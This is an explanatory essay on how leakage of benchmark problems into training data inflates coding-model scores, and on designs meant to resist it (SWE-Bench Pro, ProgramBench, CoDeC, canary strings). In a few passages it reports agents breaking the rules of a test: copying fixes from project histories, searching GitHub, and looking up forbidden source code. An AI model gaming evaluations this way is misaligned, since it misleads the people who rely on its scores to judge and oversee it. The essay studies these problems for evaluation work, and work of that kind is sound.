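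### From recall to a score

A model that can recite a fix doesn't necessarily rely on that memory during the test. The username fix is two characters long in each place, and a strong model that had read the whole issue would probably have found it anyway. To connect recall with the score, a tester would have to show that models solve problems they can recite more often than equally hard problems they can't recite. OpenAI's main evidence that exposure helps was the `edit_only` case, where GPT-5.2 knew a requirement from Django's release notes.

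A model's failure to recite a fix is also weak evidence that its training data was clean. The tester may not have found the right prompt, or the developer may have trained the model not to recite long texts. A model can also fail to use material that was certainly in its training data, as StarCoderBase did on MBPP's closest-smaller-number problem. A model trained on reworded duplicates may have gained skill without memorizing any text.

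### Guessing the fix from the issue text

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, used human experts instead of a questioning model. The experts split each SWE-bench Verified issue into pieces, ordered from general to specific, and revealed them round by round. At first the tested model saw only the problem's ID and a few pieces. It had no access to the project's files, the gold patch or the tests. After each round, the experts checked its answer for correct details about the fix that had not yet appeared in the prompt.

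Every model tested gave such details on more than 65% of the problems and reproduced part of the patch itself or information about the tests on more than 18%.

Much of the 65% could come from ordinary knowledge, because it includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, or described the logic of the repair. A programmer who knows Django well could guess which file holds the username rules, and an experienced one can often infer the repair from the symptom. The 18% is better evidence of leakage, but the experts did not report the same exercise on issues opened after the models' release, so nobody knows how many details a model that had not seen the fixes would have guessed.

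Some issues also contain the solution. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) describes one from sympy, the symbolic mathematics library, whose text includes the exact patch. According to *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026), Aleithan and colleagues examined 251 patches from an agent based on GPT-4 and found that the issue contained the complete solution in 32.67% of cases. A model can name the fix from such an issue without having memorized it. The experts' rule against counting details already in the prompt keeps these answers from being mistaken for leakage, provided the experts noticed every hint.

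*What's in a Benchmark?* also summarises a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues on whether models solve SWE-bench through skill or memory. Models such as OpenAI's o3-mini could still repair most issues, but did worse on those from outside the benchmark. Memorisation would produce that drop, but so would harder issues or less familiar projects.

### Comparing submitted patches with the reference

A tester can also look for memorised text in the solutions a model submits during a normal evaluation. Raghavendra and colleagues did this for SWE Atlas, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI. The benchmark includes 70 refactoring tasks, where the agent reorganises code without changing what it does, and 90 test-writing tasks.

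They took every patch that passed and compared it with the reference. Their first measure was the Jaccard similarity of the added lines,

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

where A is the set of lines the agent added and B the set in the reference. A copied patch would score close to 1. The second measure compares the two patches as continuous text.

| Task | Agent | Average Jaccard similarity | Average text similarity |
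|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Refactoring | GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Writing tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Writing tests | GPT-5.4 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Raghavendra and colleagues found no clear evidence of memorisation. The refactoring patches share more of their added lines with the reference than the third to a half that they describe. If two patches each add 100 lines and have 68 in common, they contain 132 different lines between them, so J is 68/132, or about 0.52. An average J of 0.51 therefore means roughly two-thirds of the lines match, and 0.35 means about half do.

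Even that much overlap can occur without leakage. Refactoring often moves existing lines to a new place, so two programmers working separately will add many of the same lines. In 64% of the tasks, the instructions also specify the interface that the new code must have. Programmers have more freedom when they write tests, and the overlap in tests was small.

Averages can hide a few exact copies among many original patches, so the share of patches with a similarity near 1 would be more informative. The agents also had internet access, so a copied patch could have come from the web. Raghavendra and colleagues checked and found that two OpenAI models had searched for content on GitHub in 4 of 210 trials, all of which failed.

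The comparison covers only patches that passed, so it misses solutions that a model remembered but used wrongly. *BenchChecker* (2026), a study of bug-fixing benchmarks, points out that a model will apply a memorised patch to the wrong code if it misjudges where the bug is. GPT-5.2 remembered a solution almost perfectly but still produced a faulty program because it misplaced the login check.

Anthropic screens its models' results on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said in a footnote that the screens had flagged some problems, and that the model's improvement over Opus 4.6 held when these were excluded. Raghavendra and colleagues write that Anthropic left the flagged problems out of its headline scores, but in the footnote Anthropic claims only that the improvement held. *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, a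 blog post, criticizes Anthropic for still reporting 64.3% on SWE-Bench Pro without identifying the flagged problems. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the score with those problems excluded.

If the improvement held, Opus 4.7 is probably better than its predecessor at this kind of work. Leakage may still have inflated both scores by similar amounts.

*Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes such a screen. Claude compares each patch with the gold patch and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the model had memorised it. Code that matches verbatim and distinctive comments raise the estimate, but Claude discounts any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. Comments are especially revealing because two programmers rarely word them the same way, since the wording doesn't affect whether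 the code works. Anthropic removed every problem with an estimate above 0.7 for any of the models, which eliminated 8% to 15% of the problems and reduced Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 percentage points.

When a function is short, a leakage test has to discount matches that would occur anyway. Codex's answer to incr_list nearly matched the reference, although OpenAI had written the problem by hand. There is one obvious way to add one to every number in a Python list, so the match is almost no evidence of leakage. Reproducing Django's username fix exactly is likewise weak evidence of exposure if the model has read the issue, but strong evidence if it was given only an ID.

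### Measuring how predictable the text is

A tester can also measure how well a model predicts a benchmark's text, without asking it to write anything. The simplest method averages the logarithms of the token probabilities over the text. A high average could mean that the model has memorised the text, but simple text also scores highly. For example, nearly any code model will give `l` a high probability after `return [(e + 1) for e in`.

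Researchers have tried to correct for this. One method, Min-K%, focuses on the most informative tokens. Another adjusts for how far a standard compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes CoDeC, a method that compares the model with itself. To check for HumanEval, a tester would measure the average log-probability the model assigns to one problem's text, then measure it again with another HumanEval problem placed in front. If the model hasn't trained on HumanEval, the extra problem usually raises the log-probability because it shows the benchmark's layout and style. If the model has trained on HumanEval, the extra problem adds little information about style and can disrupt the model's recall of the exact words.

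For each problem x, the tester calculates

Δ(x) = log-probability with the extra problem − log-probability without it

and the CoDeC score is the share of problems for which Δ(x) is below zero.

Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on models with public training data, using datasets the models had trained on and others that appeared later. With CoDeC, a dataset from training scored higher than an unseen one in 99.9% of pairs, compared with 89.6% for the compression method, 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for plain averages. In another test, fine-tuning a model on a dataset consistently raised that dataset's score above 90%. About 100 examples give a stable estimate, so HumanEval's 164 problems would be enough.

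The recommended practice is to treat a score above 80% as a warning. Most unseen datasets score below 20%, but some reach 60%. In a very varied dataset, for example, the extra item has little to do with the one being measured, so it lowers the probability about as often as it raises it, which gives a score near 50%.

CoDeC seems to detect familiarity with a type of text more than memory of particular items, so a high score doesn't prove that the benchmark leaked. After a model was fine-tuned on part of MMLU, a set of exam questions, its CoDeC score was also high on MMLU questions it had never seen. OLMo's scores rose sharply within the first 2% of its training, when the model had probably read only a small part of each dataset. Codex-S, which OpenAI trained on exercises in HumanEval's format, might therefore have scored highly even if no HumanEval problem had leaked.

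A low score can also be misleading, because adding labels or changing the spacing lowers the score even for text from the training data. A tester who formats HumanEval differently from the leaked copy could therefore miss the leak.

CoDeC also needs the model's probabilities for text that the tester supplies, so it is most practical for models with public weights. For other models, Zawalski and colleagues suggest estimating the probabilities from repeated answers, though this is less precise. They applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models on popular benchmarks, and most scored well below the warning level.

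Intermediate CoDeC scores are easy to overinterpret. For example, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, used CoDeC on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Alibaba's Qwen3-4B scored 45.9%, while Pythia-1.4B, whose training data is older than MATH, scored 14.9%. They concluded that much of the test set "is solvable by recall".

The comparison with an older model follows CoDeC's guidelines and is a reason to suspect leakage. But the score of 45.9% is far below the warning level and within the range for unseen datasets. Qwen3-4B may simply have trained on more competition mathematics. Even a very high score would not show how many problems the model could solve from memory, because CoDeC does not check answers.

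### Changing the words and the names

If a model depends on memorised text, changing the text should lower its score. Changing the text without changing the task is difficult. For example, some of the rewritten docstrings that Thureck and colleagues gave GPT-4o had probably lost details that the tests check.

Chen, Yang and colleagues took more care with SWE-bench Verified. They made four kinds of change:

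- A model reworded the issue, and a second model and an engineer checked that nothing important was missing.
- A translation program replaced the project's own names wherever the agent saw them, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It converted the agent's commands back before running them.
- Functions appeared in a different order within their files.
- An agent rewrote the code near the bug so that it did the same thing in another way.

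For the last two changes, the researchers ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and that everything else still worked.

| Model | Original | Issue reworded | Names replaced | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not given | not given | 42.3% |

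Rewording the issue had almost no effect, so these models didn't depend on its exact wording, though they could still have recognised a familiar bug described differently. Replacing names reduced performance more than any other single change. Gemini had the largest drop overall, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 problems with the strongest signs of leakage. Without its results on the other 200, it is hard to tell whether leakage or some weakness of that model explains its larger drop.

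Names also carry information. A programmer who knows Django understands what a `QuerySet` does and roughly where to find it, and would work more slowly if it were renamed `LedgerSuite`. That knowledge comes from documentation and use, and it helps with new Django bugs as much as with leaked ones. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones but submitted the same patch both times, so it could evidently solve the problem without the familiar names if it had time to explore.

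To find out whether the changes made tasks inherently harder, Chen, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model's success rate was 17.27% (19 tasks) both with and without the changes. This supports the view that familiarity caused the drop on SWE-bench Verified, but the test is small. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes there, and the same proportion of the newer tasks would be only four or five, a loss that chance could hide. The newer tasks may also come from less famous projects, where the original names were less helpful. The experiment therefore shows that models benefit from knowing a project, but doesn't show whether that benefit comes from having seen the fix.

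### Why a low score does not rule out leakage

Researchers sometimes argue that a model can't have memorised a benchmark because it fails most of the benchmark's tasks. Majdoub, Ben Charrada and Touati (2026) make this argument in *ASAD* about a debugging system they tested on the Java bugs in Defects4J. They write that repair rates would be nearly perfect if the models had simply retrieved memorised solutions, and they take the best rate, 32.5%, as proof that the models had to reason.

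The argument rules out only the extreme case in which a model has memorised almost every fix and can use what it memorised. Suppose a model has memorised the fixes for 20% of the bugs and can repair 15.6% of the others by skill. Its score is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.156, or about 32.5%. If the same model trained without the leaked fixes would repair 15.6% of all the bugs, leakage has more than doubled the score.

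StarCoderBase failed about a third of the HumanEval problems whose solutions Riddell and colleagues found in its training data.

Majdoub and colleagues also point out that their system, which assigns more agents to harder bugs, consistently beat simpler set-ups. They argue that memorisation would not produce this pattern. But a better system can also make better use of memorised fixes. If a model has memorised a fix but searches the wrong file for the bug, an extra agent that finds the right file will let the model apply the fix.

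The ASAD paper's best evidence against leakage comes from another study, which tested models directly on the text of Defects4J. It measured how predictable the code was to each model and how often the model could reproduce the next five tokens exactly. Llama-3 and Mistral models scored similarly on Defects4J and on unseen code. Memorisation may therefore have played little part in those models' results, but ASAD also ran on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3, which the finding doesn't cover.

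## Benchmarks designed to resist leakage

A model's answers rarely show how much of its score came from leakage, so some benchmark designers try to stop models from seeing the problems before the test. They write new problems, use only recent ones, alter old ones or keep the tests secret. Each of these methods makes the benchmark more expensive or harder to check.

### New problems written by hand

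OpenAI wrote HumanEval by hand in 2021 to keep it out of training data. In 2024 Matton and colleagues also used handwritten problems for LBPP (Less Basic Python Problems), but with stricter rules. Their writers, all experienced in programming contests, could invent problems or take inspiration from textbooks that were not freely available online, but could not copy exercises from the web or a language model. The team checked that no problem matched the source that inspired it or was easy to find with a web search. It rejected about a third of the proposals as unoriginal, too easy or ambiguous, and kept 161.

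Scores on the new benchmark were up to 43 percentage points lower than on HumanEval. Leakage may explain part of that drop, but the problem writers also had to produce problems that a strong Cohere model couldn't solve. To isolate the effect of leakage, the team would have needed new problems as easy as HumanEval's.

LBPP was also free of leakage only for models trained before its release. Matton and colleagues published it in full because they thought an open benchmark was more useful than a hidden one, though they knew they could not control later leakage. A leak-free score today would require another new set of problems. A set of short functions would be fairly cheap, since 161 problems at $100 each would cost about $16,000, but tasks hard enough to separate the leading models take experts much longer to write and check.

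### Problems with dates

LiveCodeBench, which Jain and colleagues introduced in 2024, continually collects new programming problems from contest sites. Because each problem has a publication date, a tester can score a model separately on problems published before and after its training cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training data. A sharp drop in score at the cutoff suggests that the older problems or their solutions were in that data.

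The later problems may just be harder, though. Comparing models with different training cutoffs helps check this. Suppose model A's training data ends in December and model B's ends the following June. If the contests became harder in January, both models should do worse from January on. If A's score drops in January and B's drops in July, leakage is the more likely cause.

This comparison relies on developers reporting their cutoffs correctly. A stated cutoff may cover only the main stage of training, while later fine-tuning uses newer material. A model can't have memorised a problem written after all its training data was collected, but it may have practised the same method on an older one. Most of the Codeforces duplicates that Spiesberger and colleagues classified were different tasks with the same algorithm. Spiesberger and colleagues still recommend continuously refreshed benchmarks,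 because these are harder to duplicate.

Comparisons between models also become less precise. Only problems newer than every model's training cutoff are free of leakage for all of them, and there may be few of those. With 50 problems, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Scores from different months are hard to compare too, because the problems differ.

*SWE-rebench* (2025) extends the idea to software projects by automatically collecting tasks from GitHub. Its benchmark has 294 tasks from 169 projects, whereas SWE-bench draws on 12. The team uses a standard evaluation procedure for its own leaderboard, partly because developers had been tuning their agents on parts of SWE-bench. Such tuning can raise a score even if the model never trained on the tasks.

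Constantly renewing a benchmark leaves little time to check its tasks. If a team examined every new batch as carefully as OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, newer models might train on the tasks before the audit ended. Tasks with known dates may therefore be most useful for checking other evidence, which is how Chen, Yang and colleagues used 110 tasks newer than GPT-5.4-mini.

### Altered versions of old problems

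A designer can also change a problem that has already leaked. EvoEval, a 2024 benchmark, contains new problems that a language model made from HumanEval problems, for example by adding requirements or combining two of them.

Suppose a designer changes `incr_list` so that it adds 2 to every number. A model that can only recite `return [(e + 1) for e in l]` will fail, but one that learned from the original how to change every element of a list will pass, so having seen the original still helps. Spiesberger and colleagues would call the old problem a semantic duplicate of the new one.

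How much of the inflation remains after the problems are altered depends on the benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies of half of the reasoning benchmark MuSR. Its accuracy rose from 66.0% to 87.9% on those problems and to 87.3% on the other half. Training on rewritten versions had almost the same effect. Because the model improved almost as much on problems it hadn't trained on, altering the ones it had trained on would probably not expose the leak. On MBPP, by contrast, training on exact copies improved accuracy almost exclusively on the copied problems, so new versions would probably remove most of the gain.

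An altered problem also needs a new reference implementation and new tests, and it may be harder or less clear than the original. The reworded HumanEval docstrings given to GPT-4o, for example, were probably less clear. A lower score on an altered benchmark therefore doesn't directly measure leakage.

### Tests that outsiders cannot see

SWE-Bench Pro combines several defences. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, a project of Scale AI, divided 1,865 tasks into three sets.

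| Set | Tasks | Source | What Scale publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Nothing so far |
| Commercial | 276 | Private code from 18 startups | Scores only |

The open-source projects all have copyleft licences, such as the GPL. These let anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a changed version must share its source on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. They offer no evidence that it does, and the code remains easy to download. OpenAI searched for leaked material in February 2026 and found some on the public set, so the licences did not prevent all leakage.

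The commercial set has stronger protection because the code itself is private. Every model that Scale tested on both sets did worse there.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 25.9% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 23.3% | 14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% |

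(The public scores come from runs with a limit of 50 turns and $2.)

Leakage of the public tasks would produce this pattern, but so would harder tasks or unfamiliar code. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page attributes the drop to unfamiliar codebases and treats the private score as more realistic. Comparing the public and held-out sets would be more informative because both come from similar projects. If models did much better on the public set, they had probably benefited from its publication. Equal scores would not rule out leakage, since the fixes for both sets are in public code. Scale Labs doesn't intend to put held-out results on its public leaderboards.

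The main objection to private tests is that outsiders can't inspect the failures and have to trust the benchmark's owner. Matton and colleagues gave this as a reason to publish LBPP. SWE-Bench Pro supports their point, because OpenAI had to read its public tasks to judge that about 30% of them were broken. The commercial tasks may have similar faults if they were prepared the same way, but nobody outside Scale can check.

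Companies' internal benchmarks are even harder to judge. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, gives the example of OpenAI's Expert-SWE. OpenAI reported scores of 73.1% for GPT-5.5 and 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe what the benchmark contains or how it was checked.

Private code is also expensive to obtain, so private benchmarks can be very small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from production code that the company licensed from other firms. Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, came first with 38.8%. The company scored 640 attempts by eight combinations of model and agent software, an average of eight per task for each combination. Repetition reduces the effect of luck within a task, but replacing one task could still change a score by up to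 10 points.

In February 2026, OpenAI nonetheless called for more benchmarks that are written in private. It pointed to its own GDPval as an example. Experts in various professions write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the answers. Human graders can accept a correct solution that a fixed test would reject, although OpenAI acknowledges that the process takes a lot of resources. A benchmark's owner could publish old tasks after replacing them, so that outsiders could at least check past scores.

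### Canary strings and passwords

Authors who publish a benchmark can make accidental leakage less likely, for example by adding a canary string, a long random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else, to every file. Model developers can then search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. The string can also help detect leakage later, because a model that can complete it from its first few characters has almost certainly trained on text that included it.

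A canary string works only if developers search their training data for it, and it protects only copies that include it. Someone who pastes one problem into a tutorial will probably leave the string out, and so will a model that rewrites the problem for a synthetic dataset. Canary strings are also little use for benchmarks like SWE-bench, because the fixes were in public projects before the benchmark existed.

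Authors can instead put the files in an encrypted archive and publish the password beside it. A web crawler may download the archive but normally can't read it, while a researcher can open it in seconds. The password doesn't stop a developer who wants to train on the contents, and the protection is lost for everyone if one user uploads the unpacked files to GitHub.

OpenAI recommended both measures after its audit of SWE-bench Verified, along with extra leakage tests for any benchmark built from public material. Both measures depend on developers wanting to avoid leakage. Most probably do, because a contaminated benchmark also misleads the company that relies on it.

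### ProgramBench and the program as specification

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), developed at Meta, uses a different form of specification. It gives an agent a finished program that the agent can run but not read, together with the program's user documentation. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and FFmpeg, which processes audio and video.

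To make a task, an agent compiles an open-source project into a runnable program. Another step removes the project's source and tests. An agent that can still read the source writes the hidden tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and record what it prints, the exit code it returns and the files it changes. This agent also measures line coverage, the share of source lines that the tests run, and adds tests for the parts it has missed. The team discards any test that the original program doesn't pass reliably or that a dummy program passes.

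The final suites contain 248,853 tests, all hidden from the agent, with a median of 770 per task. The agent can use any programming language and has six hours, up to 1,000 steps and no internet access. In May 2026, none of the nine models tested passed every test for any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks.

A runnable program answers many questions that a docstring leaves open. For example, a model that could run the reference implementation of max_element would see that it crashes on an empty list. Hidden tests are also less likely to contain unstated requirements, because the agent can run the same command as any test and see the expected result. Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used a command or option missing from the documentation.

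But running a program shows its behaviour for only one input at a time. The docstring of incr_list covers every possible list in one sentence, while running incr_list shows the result only for the lists someone tries. The agent has to work out which inputs matter, and GPT-5.6 Sol struggled to do this in the experiment by Egashira and colleagues. In ProgramBench, GPT-5.4 ran a median of only 17 commands per task, so it can't have explored the larger programs in much depth. *SpecFirst* (2026) describes a method in which agents work out the program's behaviour as a separate step.

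The program also doesn't show which behaviour is intended and which is a mistake. If the original has a bug, a new program without it can fail a test. That is fair in ProgramBench, where the task is to reproduce the behaviour exactly, but a customer who ordered a replacement would usually want the bug fixed. So the program specifies what the software does more fully than a docstring does, but a docstring can be a better guide to what its author wanted.

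ProgramBench's tests still sample only part of that behaviour. Across 100 projects, they ran an average of 79.7% of the source lines, compared with 56.8% for the projects' own tests. Coverage was much lower for some complex programs, at 46.7% for FFmpeg and 13.0% for Doxygen. Duplicate tests can also reward an agent several times for the same behaviour. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 tasks produced after an audit of the original release, includes extra checks for such duplicates.

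### Whether ProgramBench's public source code matters

The source code of all 200 programs is on GitHub, and the median project is almost eight years old, so many models have probably trained on much of it. Under the task instructions, which *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces, the agent must not look for the source and must rely on observation even if it recognises the program, but these rules can't remove what the model already knows.

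Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the role of memorization by making models write in a different language from the original. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 fell noticeably, three GPT models each gained 4.2%, and the others barely changed. The Opus models may have relied on memorized code, or the required languages may have suited them less well. The other results don't rule out leakage, because a model can translate memorized code, as CodeLlama's gains from HumanEval problems in C suggest.

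The submitted programs don't look like source code reproduced from memory. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the original programs, and models put most of their code in a few files. But a model could still remember useful details, such as the exact wording of an error message or the layout of a file, and write the rest itself.

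Some of the hidden tests may have leaked too, because Yang and colleagues told the test-writing agent to include any suitable tests from the project's existing ones, which are public. The agent being tested could get the same results by running the program, but a model that had memorized the tests would already have the inputs they use.

Vetto argues that even a model that has seen a program's source may be unable to reconstruct it from the program's behaviour. The company compares this with the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned a fact in one direction can't recall it in the other. The low scores from May support this to some extent, since memory clearly wasn't enough to complete a task, but they don't show how many individual tests memory helped a model pass.

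Private programs would be a better check. Yang and colleagues' method needs only source code that compiles, so a company could apply it to software it has never published and compare the scores. Public source code plausibly inflates ProgramBench scores somewhat, but nobody will know by how much until someone makes that comparison.

When the team allowed internet access but still prohibited cheating, a panel of nine AI judges flagged 36% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts, 21% of Claude Opus 4.6's and 20% of Gemini 3 Flash's, mostly for looking up the source. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks, so the true rates are uncertain. The team concluded that it should keep internet access off.

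### The adoption and abandonment of SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro is the most prominent trial of a leakage-resistant design. OpenAI recommended the benchmark's public set in February 2026, after finding that leakage was much rarer there than on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July because of faulty tasks, and noted that the best scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

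The two scores come from very different tests. GPT-5 scored 23.3% at medium reasoning with a limit of 50 turns and $2. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% with Anthropic's own agent software, according to Wombatech's June comparison of the leaderboards. Scores from Scale's tests show how much the conditions matter.

| Model | Limits | Public set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 50 turns and $2 | 25.9% |
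| GPT-5, high reasoning | 250 turns, no cost limit | 41.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 turns and $2 | 17.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 250 turns, no cost limit | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning | 250 turns, no cost limit | 59.1% |

Looser limits on time and money added 16 points for GPT-5 and 25 for Claude Sonnet 4, so a similar share of the 57-point rise may have come from those limits rather than from better models.

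Real progress probably explains much of the remainder. The best evidence is from the commercial set, whose code is private. The top score there was 17.8% in 2025. By October 2026, according to Morph, a company that tracks these scores, Muse Spark 1.1 led with 51.5%. The same model scored 61.5% on the public set, where the best score under the original limits had been 25.9%. The best score rose by about 34 points on private code and 36 on public code. If models had gained mostly by memorising public fixes, the private score should have fallen much further behind. However, looser limits probably contributed to both increases, and the companies that host the models may have retained some of the private tasks they received during earlier tests.

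Leakage still played some part. Besides OpenAI's findings in February, Ganhotra points to OpenAI's April announcement of GPT-5.5, which acknowledged that AI companies had seen evidence of memorisation on the public set. Some agents also copied fixes from the project histories during the test. Anthropic's 80.3% has no matching published result on the commercial set, so it is impossible to say how much of its lead over Scale's scores comes from leakage, a better model or better agent software.

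Faulty tasks can't explain the rise by themselves, because the public set contained the same faults throughout, but they do make the high scores look odd. Fable 5's score of 80.3% on all 731 tasks means it solved about 587. OpenAI's agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken, leaving 531 sound ones, so Fable 5 must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 30 of the 200, so the model passed at least 26 tasks with a different main fault, such as an over-strict test or a missing requirement.

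A good guess, leakage or a reviewer's mistake could explain each pass, as with the supposedly impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified. By the engineers' stricter count of 249 broken tasks, there are at least 36 such cases. Faults and leakage can be hard to separate because a leaked fix helps most on a task that a model couldn't otherwise pass.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-Bench Pro because of mismatches between its tests and instructions, not because its defences against leakage had failed. Those defences did nothing to prevent the mismatches. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models. In September, Scale released SWE-Bench Pro V2, whose public set contains 642 validated tasks.

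### What to publish with a score

In October 2026, Morph listed three figures that could each be mistaken for the best score on SWE-Bench Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 had 89.9% in a collection of companies' own results, while Muse Spark 1.1 had 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial set in Scale's tests. Someone who sees only one of these figures can't tell what it means. CAIS avoids part of the problem by running every model with the same agent software.

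Spiesberger and colleagues propose that developers also report scores on a control benchmark from the same field. If a model improves on the main benchmark but not on the control, it has probably learned something specific to the main benchmark. The control has to be within the model's abilities. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the control they used for MuSR, where random guessing would give about 24%, so a flat score there was weak evidence that any gains on MuSR were specific to it.

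The method can also miss leakage in code. Training Olmo 3 on duplicates of MBPP problems raised its scores on both MBPP and HumanEval, the control, so a tester could have concluded that the MBPP gain didn't come from leakage. A control with longer tasks or private code would be more informative, if the model could solve a reasonable share of it.

Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score should report how people checked the benchmark and what they removed from it, which unstated details the tests require, what the designers did about leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. They should also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks.

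Much of this would take little effort, because the companies have already done the work. OpenAI's two audits classified hundreds of tasks, but Ganhotra notes that the company didn't publish its verdict on each one. Given those verdicts, anyone with a model's task-by-task results could recalculate its score on only the tasks judged sound.

Publishing a full audit trail could cause leakage. If OpenAI published every unstated requirement in SWE-Bench Pro, later models could be trained on the list and pass tests they would otherwise fail. A list of the sound tasks, without the reasons for excluding the others, would reveal much less and still let readers correct the scores.
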